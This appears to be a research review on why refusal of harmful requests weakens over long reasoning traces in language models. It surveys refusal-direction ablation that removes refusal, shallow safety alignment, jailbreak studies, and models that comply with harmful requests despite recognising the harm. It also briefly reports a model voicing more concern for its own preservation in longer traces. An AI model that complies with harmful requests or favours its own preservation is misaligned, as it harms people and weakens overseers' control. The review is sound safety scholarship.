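# Why trained refusal and safety behaviour weaken over long reasoning traces

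## How refusal is trained, and four explanations of why it might fade

A language model refuses when it declines a harmful request in its final answer. Developers train chat models to refuse, and the models mostly do so when the harmful request is plainly worded. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long stretch of text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its final answer. The extra text improves results in mathematics and programming. Several research groups have found that reasoning models sometimes answer harmful requests after reasoning at length, even when they have noted the harm in the trace. The groups disagree about the cause and about whether "fading" is the right word, since it implies that a refusal was present at the start and gradually weakened.

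### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After its first training, on a large body of text, it is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of refusing. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate example replies, including refusals of harmful requests. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model trained on human preferences scores the first model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, without a scoring model.

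Refusal examples can be a tiny part of this material. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model family whose developers publish their training data, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the composition of the mix. One of the safety sets, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of about 2.1 million supervised examples and 2,203 of about 150,000 preference pairs. Their effect is still large. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, at each stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. (Many papers call this the attack success rate even when there is no attack.) On the benchmark SORRY-Bench, the rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning of the ordinary chat version. DPO raised it again, and the finished chat model was at 3.9%. The reasoning version went from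 8.9% after supervised fine-tuning to 7.6% at the end. The two versions had different training data and objectives, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

Reasoning models differ widely in how much refusal training they receive. OpenAI's recipe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) has the model reason over written safety policies during supervised training, then uses a reinforcement-learning reward that penalises unsafe output according to its severity. Some distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces, receive much less. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1 went through reinforcement learning with a dedicated safety reward, but that DeepSeek documents no such training for the small models distilled from it. A distilled model that complies after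 a long trace may therefore have had only a weak tendency to refuse in the first place.

### The boundary between prompt and reply

Software wraps each user request in a chat template, a set of marker tokens that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. In an ordinary chat model, the reply begins with the next token after the template. Whether the model refuses therefore has to be settled at that boundary, in the sense that the outcome rarely changes afterwards. The markers themselves contribute to refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the template tokens after the request reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3.

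Safety training also acts mainly on the tokens just past the boundary. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the base models behind them. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written out, and at each position k of the answer they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token diverged:

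D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here x is the request, y_<k is the answer before position k, and the divergence is zero when the two models make the same predictions. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so deep into a harmful answer the chat model behaved much like a model with no safety training.

In a further experiment, Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their replies with a stock refusal phrase and then continue freely. The compliance rate of base Llama 2 dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and that of base Gemma from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can succeed by changing only the opening of a reply.

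Neither stage of training teaches the model to stop once it has begun a harmful reply. People who write supervised examples do not naturally write replies that start to help with a crime and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model opens with refusals, almost none of them begin harmfully, so training almost never penalises the text that would follow a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues call the result shallow safety alignment. It comes from the usual training methods, and other methods do better. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training schedule raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the reply to 9.0, from 3.3 with standard DPO.

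All of this concerns models that answer immediately. A reasoning model writes its trace first, so its answer may begin thousands of tokens after the prompt ends.

### Reading refusal inside the model

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Part of that output comes from attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each earlier token a relevance score, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the information from those tokens.

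Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the residual stream. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and template token, and subtracted:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

They kept the vector that controlled refusal best on separate test requests, choosing from the candidates at all layers and template positions. This vector is the refusal direction. A small example shows the arithmetic with two numbers per activation instead of several thousand. Suppose two harmful requests give the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 5), and two harmless ones give (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). Then r = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation x = (2,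 6) has a refusal component of r̂ · x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.0, close to the harmful average of 6.4 and far from the harmless average of 1.4.

Ablation means switching off a component or removing a direction to see what behaviour depends on it. Removing a direction uses the rule x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂, which turns (2, 6) into (−1.6, 1.2), where the refusal component is zero. Steering means adding a direction to push behaviour one way. The rule x′ = x + r moves the harmless activation (2, 1) to (5, 5), among the activations for harmful requests. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, ablating the refusal direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests that the models otherwise nearly always refused. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

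A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) uses one that computes P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b), where h is the activation at some token, w and b are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Trained on 256 examples, it was over 95% accurate on held-out ones. But a probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Ablation and steering are needed to show that the model's behaviour depends on it.

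The term "refusal direction" is slightly too strong. Arditi and colleagues concede that the vector might stand for "harm" or "danger". *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of directions, up to five-dimensional, that control refusal equally. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A drop along one direction is therefore a drop in only one measure of refusal.

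To address this ambiguity, Zhao and colleagues examined harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last token of the template, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated).

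Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the directions do different things. They attached a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, so that "No" became the right response to a harmless request. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the response to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which suggests that this direction promotes the wording of refusal without changing the model's assessment of harm. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests likewise left its harmfulness reading almost unchanged. A model can therefore stop refusing while still recognising harm, so it can call a request dangerous in its trace and then fulfil it in its answer.

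### What the trace adds

Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that a reasoning model's decision can occur at three points: between the prompt and the trace, during the trace, or between the trace and the answer. The trace can affect the decision because each sentence the model writes becomes input for what follows. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) concludes that refusal in a reasoning model is represented jointly in the activations and the written text. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction works less reliably in reasoning models than in chat models.

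### Four explanations

Refusal dilution is the claim that the refusal signal weakens gradually as the trace grows. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), a paper on attacks. The paper tracks the refusal component r̂ · x at the last input token and reports that, for harmless requests, this component hardly changes with the length of the reasoning. If dilution is right, the component should fall smoothly on harmful requests as the reasoning gets longer, and adding the refusal direction back late in the trace should restore refusal.

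The attention-decay explanation places the loss at an earlier step, when the model attends to the request. An attention head's weights sum to one, so the request competes with a long trace for a fixed total. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for safety, following similar work on ordinary instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports that models follow a user's constraints less well as traces lengthen, and that repeating the constraint at the end of the trace helps. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) uses an attention analysis to examine how reasoning moves a model's focus off the constraints. If the explanation is right, weight on the request should shrink as the trace lengthens, refusal should fail where that weight has shrunk most, and restating the request just before the answer should restore refusal. One of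 Wu and colleagues' own results fits their account poorly. With no attack involved, the models they tested refused 99.6% to 99.8% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 100% with it off, so any attention the request lost had almost no effect on refusal.

The third explanation is that reasoning training itself weakens refusal, and the length of the trace matters little. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check, and on these tasks a refusal never earns a reward. Distillation on worked solutions also teaches the model to answer rather than refuse. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models with this kind of training comply with harmful requests far more often than the models they started from, yet still label 95% to 99% of a benchmark's harmful requests unsafe when asked. Zhao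 and colleagues describe the same split. If this explanation is right, a model should refuse less after reasoning training than before it, at short traces as well as long ones. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) disputes the premise, arguing from experiments and theory that RLVR improves reasoning without degrading safety.

The persona drift explanation treats refusal as part of a character, the helpful and harmless assistant that developers train a model to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) argue that this training "only loosely tethers" the model to the role. They measure how close the model is to the role along a direction in its activations, which they call the assistant axis. If the model drifts from the role during a long trace, its activations should move away from the assistant end of the axis before a harmful answer appears, and the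 character's other traits should change along with refusal. Lu and colleagues studied drift over conversations, so applying their work to a single trace is an extrapolation.

The explanations can overlap. In one small chat model, Arditi and colleagues found that the attention heads contributing most to the refusal direction normally attend to the request. Under an attack, these heads attended to other text instead, and their contribution fell sharply. If a long trace had the same effect, attention decay would cause dilution.

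### Three patterns behind the same outcome

A long trace and a harmful answer are not enough to show how refusal failed. A probe that scored refusal from 0 to 1 at the start, middle and end of the trace could help distinguish three possibilities. Scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 would mean that refusal was weak from the first token. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 would mean that it declined as the trace grew longer, while scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would mean that it stayed intact until something suppressed it at the end. These scores are invented, but researchers have argued for each pattern.

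*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports that a probe on the first token of the trace already predicts the outcome well, and that the signal rises sharply at the end of the prompt. This leaves little room for refusal to weaken during the trace, whereas under dilution, attention decay or drift it should decline gradually. Yin and colleagues found that in several poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score climbs, holds steady and then falls abruptly at the last few tokens of the trace, a drop they named the refusal cliff. None of those three explanations accounts for this pattern without some addition. The remaining explanation, reasoning training, is compatible with both a late drop and weakness from the start, so it is harder to refute from scores alone.

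Even a clear correlation between trace length and compliance would not show that longer reasoning weakens refusal, because a model already likely to comply may write a longer trace while planning a full answer. Researchers have to vary the length themselves or measure the model's safety signal as the trace unfolds, and that measurement depends on which token they use. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal is far clearer at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn than at the words the model has just generated, and that inserting those tokens midway through a reply exposes the signal again. A low reading at an ordinary word in the middle of a trace is therefore weak evidence that the refusal has gone.

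## What happens to refusal when the length of reasoning is changed

The most direct test of fading is to have one model answer the same harmful requests after reasoning for different lengths and count the refusals. All of the four explanations except reasoning training predict fewer refusals as the trace grows. These experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because the usual ways of changing the length also change something else.

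### The pilot on s1-32B

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* includes a small pilot experiment on s1-32B, an open reasoning model, using 100 harmful instructions from the benchmark HarmBench. When the researchers cut the reasoning trace down to a short placeholder, the model complied with 27% of the instructions. It complied with 51% when it reasoned as it normally does, and with 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason step by step for longer.

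Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. A percentage p measured on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.4 points for the 27% and 5.0 points for the 51%. The difference between them is 24 points, with a standard error of √(4.4² + 5.0²), or about 6.7 points, if the two conditions are treated as independent samples.

The design is a more serious problem, because the extended condition changed the prompt as well as the length. Telling a model to work through a request at length also tells it to do the task thoroughly, which might raise compliance even if the trace grew no longer. The pilot had no condition to test for this. In the minimal condition, a placeholder replaced the reasoning the model normally writes, and the model may never have seen anything like that in training. Only the 51% figure describes how s1-32B ordinarily behaves.

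### No thinking, short thinking and forced thinking

In *SafeChain*, a larger study, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with the default trace, an empty trace, a trace opened with one ready-made sentence about not needing to think much, and a forced longer trace. To force a longer trace, they removed the end-of-reasoning marker each time the model produced it, sometimes adding the word "Wait", until they had done so ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to the 310 harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark.

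| Model size (parameters) | Empty trace | One ready-made sentence | Default trace | Forced longer trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 95.2 | 71.2 | 19.2 | 31.0 |
| 7 billion | 99.7 | 94.2 | 36.4 | 42.2 |
| 8 billion | 99.7 | 98.1 | 46.6 | 61.3 |
| 14 billion | 99.7 | 99.4 | 42.8 | 73.2 |
| 32 billion | 99.7 | 99.7 | 50.5 | 76.4 |
| 70 billion | 99.7 | 99.7 | 55.3 | 86.9 |

All six models scored higher on safety with the forced longer trace than with their default trace, so safety does not fall steadily with length here. Dilution predicts the lowest scores for the longer trace. The gain for the 7-billion-parameter model is within sampling error, but the largest model gained 31.6 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a longer trace lets the model reflect on its reasoning and correct it. The word "Wait" might also prompt this by itself, since in ordinary writing it often introduces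 a second thought.

These models still gave safe responses to almost everything when their reasoning trace was empty. This is evidence against the simplest version of the reasoning-training explanation, in which training weakens refusal at every trace length. Reasoning training could be responsible only if it taught the models to comply while reasoning but did not change their immediate responses.

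Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues had a classifier judge the trace and the answer together, and an empty trace cannot contain anything unsafe. When they scored the two parts separately for the DeepSeek-R1 family, 41.1% of responses to StrongReject were safe in both parts and another 22.4% had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. In total, 63.5% of the answers were safe, higher than most of the default scores in the table but far below the scores for an empty trace. The classifier also rated safety rather than refusal, so a useless or evasive answer could count as safe.

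### Fixed budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens

The strongest evidence against a general effect of length comes from Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*. They made open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters reason for set budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model was about to stop early, they added "Wait," to make it continue. When it reached the budget, they closed the trace and added "Final Answer:". On SORRY-Bench, refusal in the final answer changed only slightly as the budget grew. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of the requests at every budget.

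This design deals with one weakness of the s1-32B pilot, which is that the words added to the end of each trace might make a model more willing to answer. The request and the added words were the same at every budget, so this effect could not by itself produce a trend or hide one. If refusal weakened steadily as the trace grew, a 160-fold increase in length should have reduced it. Ri and colleagues likewise report that forcing models to think past their natural stopping point does not change whether they refuse.

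The traces told a different story. When Wu and colleagues judged only the reasoning and ignored the answer, safety on the same benchmark dropped by 20% to 40% as the budget grew. This looks like fading, but they point out that it would happen even if the model's tendencies stayed constant. If each token carries at least a small risk p of being unsafe, whatever came before it, then the chance that a trace of L tokens contains something unsafe is at least

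1 − (1 − p)^L

If, for illustration, each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing unsafe content, about 1% of 100-token traces and 80% of 16,000-token traces would contain some. Because the risk per token is the same in both cases, a count of unsafe traces cannot show that the model's safety behaviour has weakened. The refusal rate in final answers does not have this problem, because each trace has one final answer regardless of its length.

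These results also help to explain the large gaps in *SafeChain*. A judge that reads the trace and answer together will penalise long traces for the reason just given. Also, the shortest budget in this experiment still allowed 100 tokens of the model's own reasoning, whereas an empty trace allowed none. The two experiments are compatible if safety depends mainly on whether the model reasons at all, and changes little between a short trace and a long one.

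### OpenAI's evidence that more reasoning helps

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer reasoning can make refusal more reliable (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). They varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, used before answering. They tested the models with 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies, each combined with 35 known attacks, and averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the responses to each request. These averages improved almost continuously as the models used more computation.

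In a separate test, forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of computation, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels between were about equal, at 15.6 to 16.8. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other levels. At the lowest level, 36% of them worked, and at each higher level in turn, 30%, 21%, 20% and 19% did. With 80 prompts per level, the drop from 36% to 19% is about two and a half standard errors, while the top three levels barely differ. So most of the benefit on this second measure came from moving away from very short reasoning.

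Zaremba and colleagues argue that extra reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already knows to an unfamiliar case. This is also the idea behind deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason over written safety policies. Their results support it best on tasks with an unambiguous right answer, where the success rate of attacks often approached zero as computation increased. They found little evidence that more computation helped on requests for dual-use information, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes. They attribute this mainly to their grader, which marked as harmful some answers that OpenAI's policies would allow.

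Wu and colleagues later found that longer reasoning budgets helped open models ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, but left their refusal of harmful requests about the same. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and reports this pattern across its experiments. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies. OpenAI's o1 models had extensive safety training, and longer reasoning gave them more chances to apply it, whereas a distilled model with little safety training has less to apply.

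Refusal may still fade in some models or under some conditions, but these results rule out a general law that more reasoning means less refusal. Any explanation based on length also has to account for why o1 became safer.

### Effort settings

Users of commercial models usually cannot set the length of a trace. They choose an effort level, such as low or high, and the developer determines what each level does. In *HireWatch* (2026), a test of how well models comply with US employment law, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about three times as much reasoning at high effort (2,954 characters) as at low effort (908). But *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which covers eight models and four benchmarks, concludes that effort levels do not behave like an ordered scale. Higher effort often raised overall success but failed on some tasks that lower effort had solved. The paper also calls on providers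 to specify what each level controls.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports that GPT-5-mini, under attack, complied with 72% of 50 harmful requests at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. Each figure has a 95% margin of error of about 12 or 13 points, and the largest difference between them is 8 points, or four requests. Even if the model changed its behaviour on only those four requests, the most favourable case for a real effect, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take about 490 requests at each level. The figures are compatible with a modest increase in compliance, a modest decrease or no change.

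Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) obtained a clearer result in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, which studies harmful goals that the user never states and the model has to infer from its input. Models refused more often with more reasoning effort, and an analysis of the traces linked part of the improvement to better recognition of harmful intent. The models still gave some unsafe answers at the higher settings.

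Reasoning also helped in a test of agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which the instruction and every screen are harmless, but two facts on different screens make the action dangerous. In one task, the agent is asked to book a spa session for a pregnant client. One page gives the water temperature as 40 °C, and another records medical advice to avoid water above 38 °C. Most of the openly available and lower-cost models in the test carried out the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of runs without reasoning and in 17.5% to 51.9% of runs with it.

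In both studies the model has to discover the harm, so it is unsurprising that reasoning helps. Fading would be easier to see on requests that are obviously harmful from the start, where the model could only lose its initial refusal.

*SEAM* also shows how a low rate of harm can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs at low effort and 0.2% at high effort, but in 93% of the high-effort runs it repeated itself without making progress until it ran out of steps. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute the 0.2% to unfinished work and not to refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 also stayed at or below 3.6%, but three of the five configurations of these commercial models completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless versions of the tasks. A comparison across effort levels needs results on those harmless versions, because an agent that does nothing will also have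 a low rate of harm.

### What else changes with length

Four other differences between short and long traces could produce an apparent effect of length, or conceal a real one.

Harder requests tend to produce longer traces. Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded less often at higher levels of requested computation. Within every level except the lowest, however, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases of median length. Both findings can hold if some requests confuse a model and also make it reason for longer. Jiang and colleagues also observed that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones, but they counted the answer as well as the reasoning, and a detailed harmful answer is naturally longer than a refusal.

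The effect of extra reasoning also depends on its subject. A model can generate 10,000 tokens about whether a request is harmful, how to fulfil it or something unrelated. According to the attention-decay explanation, all three draw attention away from the original request, but only the first is likely to direct attention back to the harm. An experiment that lengthens the trace with unrelated reasoning therefore does not show what happens when a model reasons longer about the request itself.

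Adding unrelated text to the input partly tests the attention-decay explanation. Fu and colleagues tested 15 models on harmful requests placed in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. When the context stated the request outright, the average share of safe outcomes fell from 100% with no added text to 95% with 64,000 tokens, although Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%. When the models had to infer the harmful goal from two pieces of information, the average fell from 60% to 45%. Most models can therefore find and refuse an explicit request within long unrelated text. This weakens the attention-decay explanation but doesn't refute it, because a model's own reasoning may affect it differently from text that someone else supplied.

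Forcing a model to continue reasoning can harm its general performance. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), researchers repeatedly added "Wait" to traces on three sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy declined as the minimum length increased. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes other tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. If refusal also fell when models were forced to continue, the cause might be a general loss of quality rather than something specific to safety. Running a control task unrelated to harm at the same lengths would help distinguish the two. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* also reports that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation in longer traces. Such changes in character would be expected alongside a loss of refusal under persona drift, but one trait in one model is weak evidence for it.

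Cutting a trace short may also lower refusal, because many traces begin by restating what the user wants, and a model stopped after 100 tokens may not yet have considered whether to help. If truncation lowered refusal at small budgets and length lowered it at large ones, the two effects together could produce the flat line that Wu and colleagues found. But this explanation is unlikely, because the effects would have to cancel out across the whole range of budgets and in models from several families.

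## Measurements of attention to the original request

According to the attention-decay explanation, the model attends less to the original request as the trace grows. Refusal rates at different trace lengths do not show whether this happens. Several groups have measured attention during reasoning, but most studied instructions about the form of an answer, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, so their results are only indirect evidence about refusal.

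### Crowding-out and distance

An attention head turns its relevance scores into weights with a function called the softmax. A token i with score s_i receives the weight

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The sum in the denominator covers every token so far, so each new token of the trace takes some weight from the others. Suppose that a request has m tokens, that the trace has L tokens with equal scores, and that each request token scores Δ higher than a trace token. The request's share of the head's attention is then

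share = m·e^Δ / (m·e^Δ + L)

In a hypothetical attention head, each token of a 50-token request scores 4 points higher than each trace token. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the whole request weighs as much as 2,730 trace tokens. It holds 73% of the head's attention after 1,000 trace tokens, 21% after 10,000 and 5% after 47,000. The scores stay the same, so the request loses its share only because the trace gets longer, an effect that can be called crowding-out.

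A head could compensate by giving the request a larger advantage as the trace grows. Solving the formula for Δ gives

Δ = ln(L/m) + ln(share / (1 − share))

The advantage needed to keep a constant share therefore grows with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase. To keep a 73% share, the request in the example would need an advantage of 4.0 at 1,000 tokens, 6.3 at 10,000 and 7.9 at 47,000. This increase is modest enough that an attention head might learn to produce it.

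The request can also lose attention because its own score declines with distance. A model has information about token positions when it computes the scores, and it may learn to score distant tokens lower. If the advantage in the example fell from 4 to 3 by the time the trace reached 10,000 tokens, the request would hold 9% of the attention instead of 21%. If scores decline with distance, moving the request closer to the answer should increase its share of attention. Moving it would make no difference under pure crowding-out, where only the amount of competing text matters.

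Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, measured how attention scores decline with distance. They had the open models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B-it reason through 60 competition mathematics problems, and a larger model picked out the five to seven most important statements in each trace. They then inserted line breaks and spaces between each statement and the answer, increasing the distance by up to 40%. At the largest distance, the average attention score between the answer and the key statement had fallen by 19.2% in the last layer of Qwen3-8B. In Gemma-4-31B-it, it had fallen by 3.3% in the last layer that attends to the whole context. They took the scores before the softmax, so crowding-out cannot explain the decline.

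These percentages are hard to convert into attention weights. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so if the scores of all earlier tokens fell by the same amount, the weights would not change. Lei and colleagues report scores for the key statements but not for the competing tokens. An increase of 40% is also small compared with the growth of a trace from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. The statements came from the model's own reasoning, and the results might differ for a user's request.

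Another of their experiments happens to bear on crowding-out. They gave Qwen3-8B a list of key insights from its own trace, about 240 tokens long, and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer. With the list alone, the probability was 0.387. When they put about 16,700 random tokens before the list, it fell to 0.127. Crowding-out predicts such a fall, but a decline with distance does not, because the list was still right next to the answer. Random tokens might also disrupt the model in other ways, however. When the genuine trace came before the list instead, the probability was 0.545, so the content of the competing text matters as well as its length.

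The formula also leaves out restatements of the request, which real traces usually contain. A head can get the same information by attending to tokens that paraphrase the request. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads (32 in each of 36 layers), and a few that still attend to the request might be enough to preserve its influence. A low average share of attention is therefore weak evidence that the request has stopped influencing the model.

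### Attention to constraints during the answer

*When Thinking Fails* compares models' attention to an instruction's constraints with and without reasoning. The researchers ran each model twice on the same instruction, once with an immediate answer and once with a prompt to reason step by step first. GPT-4o marked the words that stated a constraint. For each token of the answer, the researchers averaged the attention weights on those words over all heads and layers.

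In most cases, average attention to the constraint was lower after reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, the drop was larger on instructions where reasoning had made the answer worse, particularly in the early and middle layers. Where reasoning had improved the answer, attention to the constraint often rose while the model was writing the answer.

The general drop in attention is not very informative, because it would occur even if no head changed its behaviour. The weights are taken after the softmax, so they sum to one, and the run with reasoning spreads them over more tokens. Lei and colleagues avoided such weights for this reason. The difference between better and worse answers is more informative. It could in principle have arisen because the cases that got worse had longer traces, but the researchers found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning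 and how well models followed instructions.

That lack of correlation also counts against the attention-decay explanation. Crowding-out increases with every token, so if it were the main cause of broken constraints, longer reasoning should break more of them. The researchers' review of more than 1,500 examples suggests another cause. After reasoning, models often concentrated on the content of the answer and neglected simple requirements, or they added explanations and translations that broke a constraint. A model could do either after a short trace.

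Most of the evidence in *When Thinking Fails* also comes from chat models prompted to reason, rather than models trained to do it. Prompting Llama 3 8B to reason lowered its accuracy on the IFEval benchmark from 75.2% to 59.0%. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trained thinking mode lowered its accuracy only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found that failure was associated with more attention to constraints. (They are a different group from the Qi and colleagues who described shallow safety alignment.) They took tasks that a model had solved, derived five constraints from each successful answer, covering its length, keywords, style, method and structure, and ran the model again with these constraints added to the task. Performance fell even though the model's original answers already met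 all five constraints. Across mathematics, question answering and programming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the tasks on average, and many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%.

To measure attention, Qi and colleagues took the smallest set of tokens that together received half of a head's attention. They then divided the constraint tokens' share of this set by their share of the whole context. A score of 1 means that constraint tokens appear in the set as often as chance would predict. In seven models working on mathematics problems, failed generations had higher scores than successful ones at most steps. Scores rose in both groups as generation went on, but those of failed generations rose much more steeply near the end.

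Part of the rise comes from dividing by the constraints' share of the context, which shrinks as the context grows. Suppose that the constraints take up 100 tokens and make up 10% of the high-attention set throughout. As the context grows from 500 to 5,000 tokens, their share of it falls from 20% to 2%, and the score rises from 0.5 to 5. This effect explains less of the gap between failures and successes, because contexts with prompts of similar length are about equally long at the same token position.

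In *When Thinking Fails*, a model fails when it breaks a constraint, whereas Qi and colleagues count a generation as failed when its answer to the task is wrong, whether or not it meets the constraints. Their result is compatible with competition for a fixed amount of attention, since a head that concentrates on the constraints has less left for the problem. Causation may also run the other way, with a struggling model returning to its instructions more often. Still, the result counts against a simple account in which instructions steadily lose attention and this loss causes the failures.

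### Repeating the instruction before the answer

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* measures how instruction-following varies with trace length, but does not measure attention. Its benchmark has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three constraints that a program can check. The researchers sorted the responses of three models into six groups by trace length, and all three models followed fewer constraints in the groups with longer traces.

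Problem difficulty could explain this whole pattern, since the same paper reports that models follow constraints less well on hard problems, which also tend to need longer traces.

The researchers also lengthened traces directly by adding "Wait" two to eight times when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B tried to stop. On easy problems from the GSM8K dataset, the model followed a steadily smaller share of constraints as the number of additions rose. This method avoids comparing short traces on easy problems with long traces on hard ones. However, the constraint's distance may not be the cause of the decline, because a model forced to continue may perform worse in general, as the studies of forced reasoning in mathematics found.

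To test that possibility, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they added "Wait" and then repeated the constraint at the end of the trace, just before the answer. The table shows the effect on full compliance, where a response meets all of its constraints, and on the share of problems solved.

| Model | Full compliance, original | Full compliance, repeated | Solved, original | Solved, repeated |
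|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% | 21.7% | 31.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 59.3% | 70.0% | 63.8% |

In a third model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, repetition raised the share of individual constraints followed only slightly, from 32.3% to 33.1%, while the share of problems solved fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

Most of the support comes from Qwen3-32B. Its gain of 15.5 points on 420 problems is about four and a half standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent. The gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is less than two standard errors, and the gain for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B is very small. Even with the repetition, Qwen3-32B broke at least one constraint on about 41% of the problems, so the distance between the constraint and the answer is only part of the reason models ignore constraints.

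Repeating the constraint still provides stronger evidence than a correlation with length, because the researchers changed only what came after the reasoning. The problem and the constraint stayed the same, so difficulty cannot explain the gain. The gain also shows that the model could follow many of the constraints it had ignored. A reminder should not have helped if the model had been unable to follow them, or if reasoning training had entirely removed its tendency to do so.

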